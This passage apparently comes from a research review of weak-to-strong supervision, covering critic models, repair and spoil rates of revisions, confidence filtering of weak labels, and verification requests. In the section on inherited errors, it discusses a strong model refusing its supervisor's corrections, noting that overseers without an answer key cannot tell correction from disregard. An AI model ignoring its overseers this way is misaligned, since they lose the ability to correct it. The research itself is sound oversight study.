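The trained critic is not a clear case of weak supervision, however. Before its extra training, the 7B model solved 74.0% of the problems alone, only three percentage points below the 72B model. It was then trained on about 4,500 critiques written by the 72B model, followed by human judgements of individual solution steps. Some of the knowledge in its critiques may therefore have come from the 72B model, filtered by people who knew which steps were right.

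The low number of spoiled answers also doesn't show that the 72B model resisted bad criticism, because a correct solution was at risk only when the critic rejected it. To measure resistance, we would need to know how many correct solutions the critic rejected and how many of those the 72B model then made incorrect.

Models that critique code can be trained without human judgements, because tests can show whether a revised program works. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B when its comments led to a working program. Repeated rounds of its criticism improved the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, on difficult competition problems by up to 23.5% in relative terms.

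Xie and colleagues also counted repaired and spoiled programs when the critic's own base model wrote the code. That model solved 7.88% of the problems on its first attempt. The table gives the results of one round of criticism as percentages of all problems:

| Critic | Repaired | Spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no extra training | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Trained on example critiques | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
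| Also rewarded for successful revisions | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

The second critic broke 38% of the programs that had worked, yet the success rate still rose slightly, because the model had started with few correct programs and many wrong ones to fix. The final stage of training lowered that 38% to 11% and also increased repairs.

*RealCritic* (2025) found a less favourable trade-off when models criticised and corrected solutions. Models generally had more room to fix errors in another model's solution than in their own, but they were also more likely to change correct answers to wrong ones.

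A critic may be useful even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4, a far stronger model used as the reference, agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on answers. Agreement alone can be misleading, however, because a critic that rejected every answer would score about as well if 95% of the answers were wrong.

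### Inherited errors and resistance to correction

A strong model inherits its supervisor's errors if it always yields and can't be corrected if it never does. In the earlier example of models with 90% and 60% accuracy, always yielding would lower the strong model's accuracy by 30 points, while never yielding would make it miss only six valid corrections per hundred questions. Ignoring the supervisor is therefore much safer than always yielding in this example.

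The balance changes when the supervisor knows more of what the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, since the teacher has trained on the task and the larger student knows things the teacher doesn't. The student would stay at 60% if it kept all its first answers, and would reach only 70% if it copied all the labels.

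On questions with an answer key, researchers can count how often a student was right to disagree, but people who supervise a system on tasks beyond their own ability would have no key. If the system rejected a label, it might be correcting a mistake or ignoring what they wanted, and they might not be able to tell which from its answer alone.

One way to reduce the problem is to train only on labels that are likely to be right. Burns and colleagues tried keeping just the 5–20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that filtering out wrong labels can also leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does badly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and recovered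 up to 100% of the gap for some models on mathematics.

Filtering weak labels by confidence also fails if the supervisor is confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that these confident errors can disrupt a student's learning when the new questions differ from those the supervisor learned on. It treats the main task as working out which weak labels to trust, so it does not assume that either model is always right when they disagree.

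A supervisor can also ask for a check without suggesting an answer. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to criticism of their scientific reasoning, gives two examples in which the user only asked the model to verify its work. In one, the model first assumed that plants in harsh dunes depend mainly on survival, then checked and correctly answered that they spread mostly by cloning themselves. Such a request can't pass on a wrong answer, but it can still do harm, as it did in the "Are you sure?" tests.
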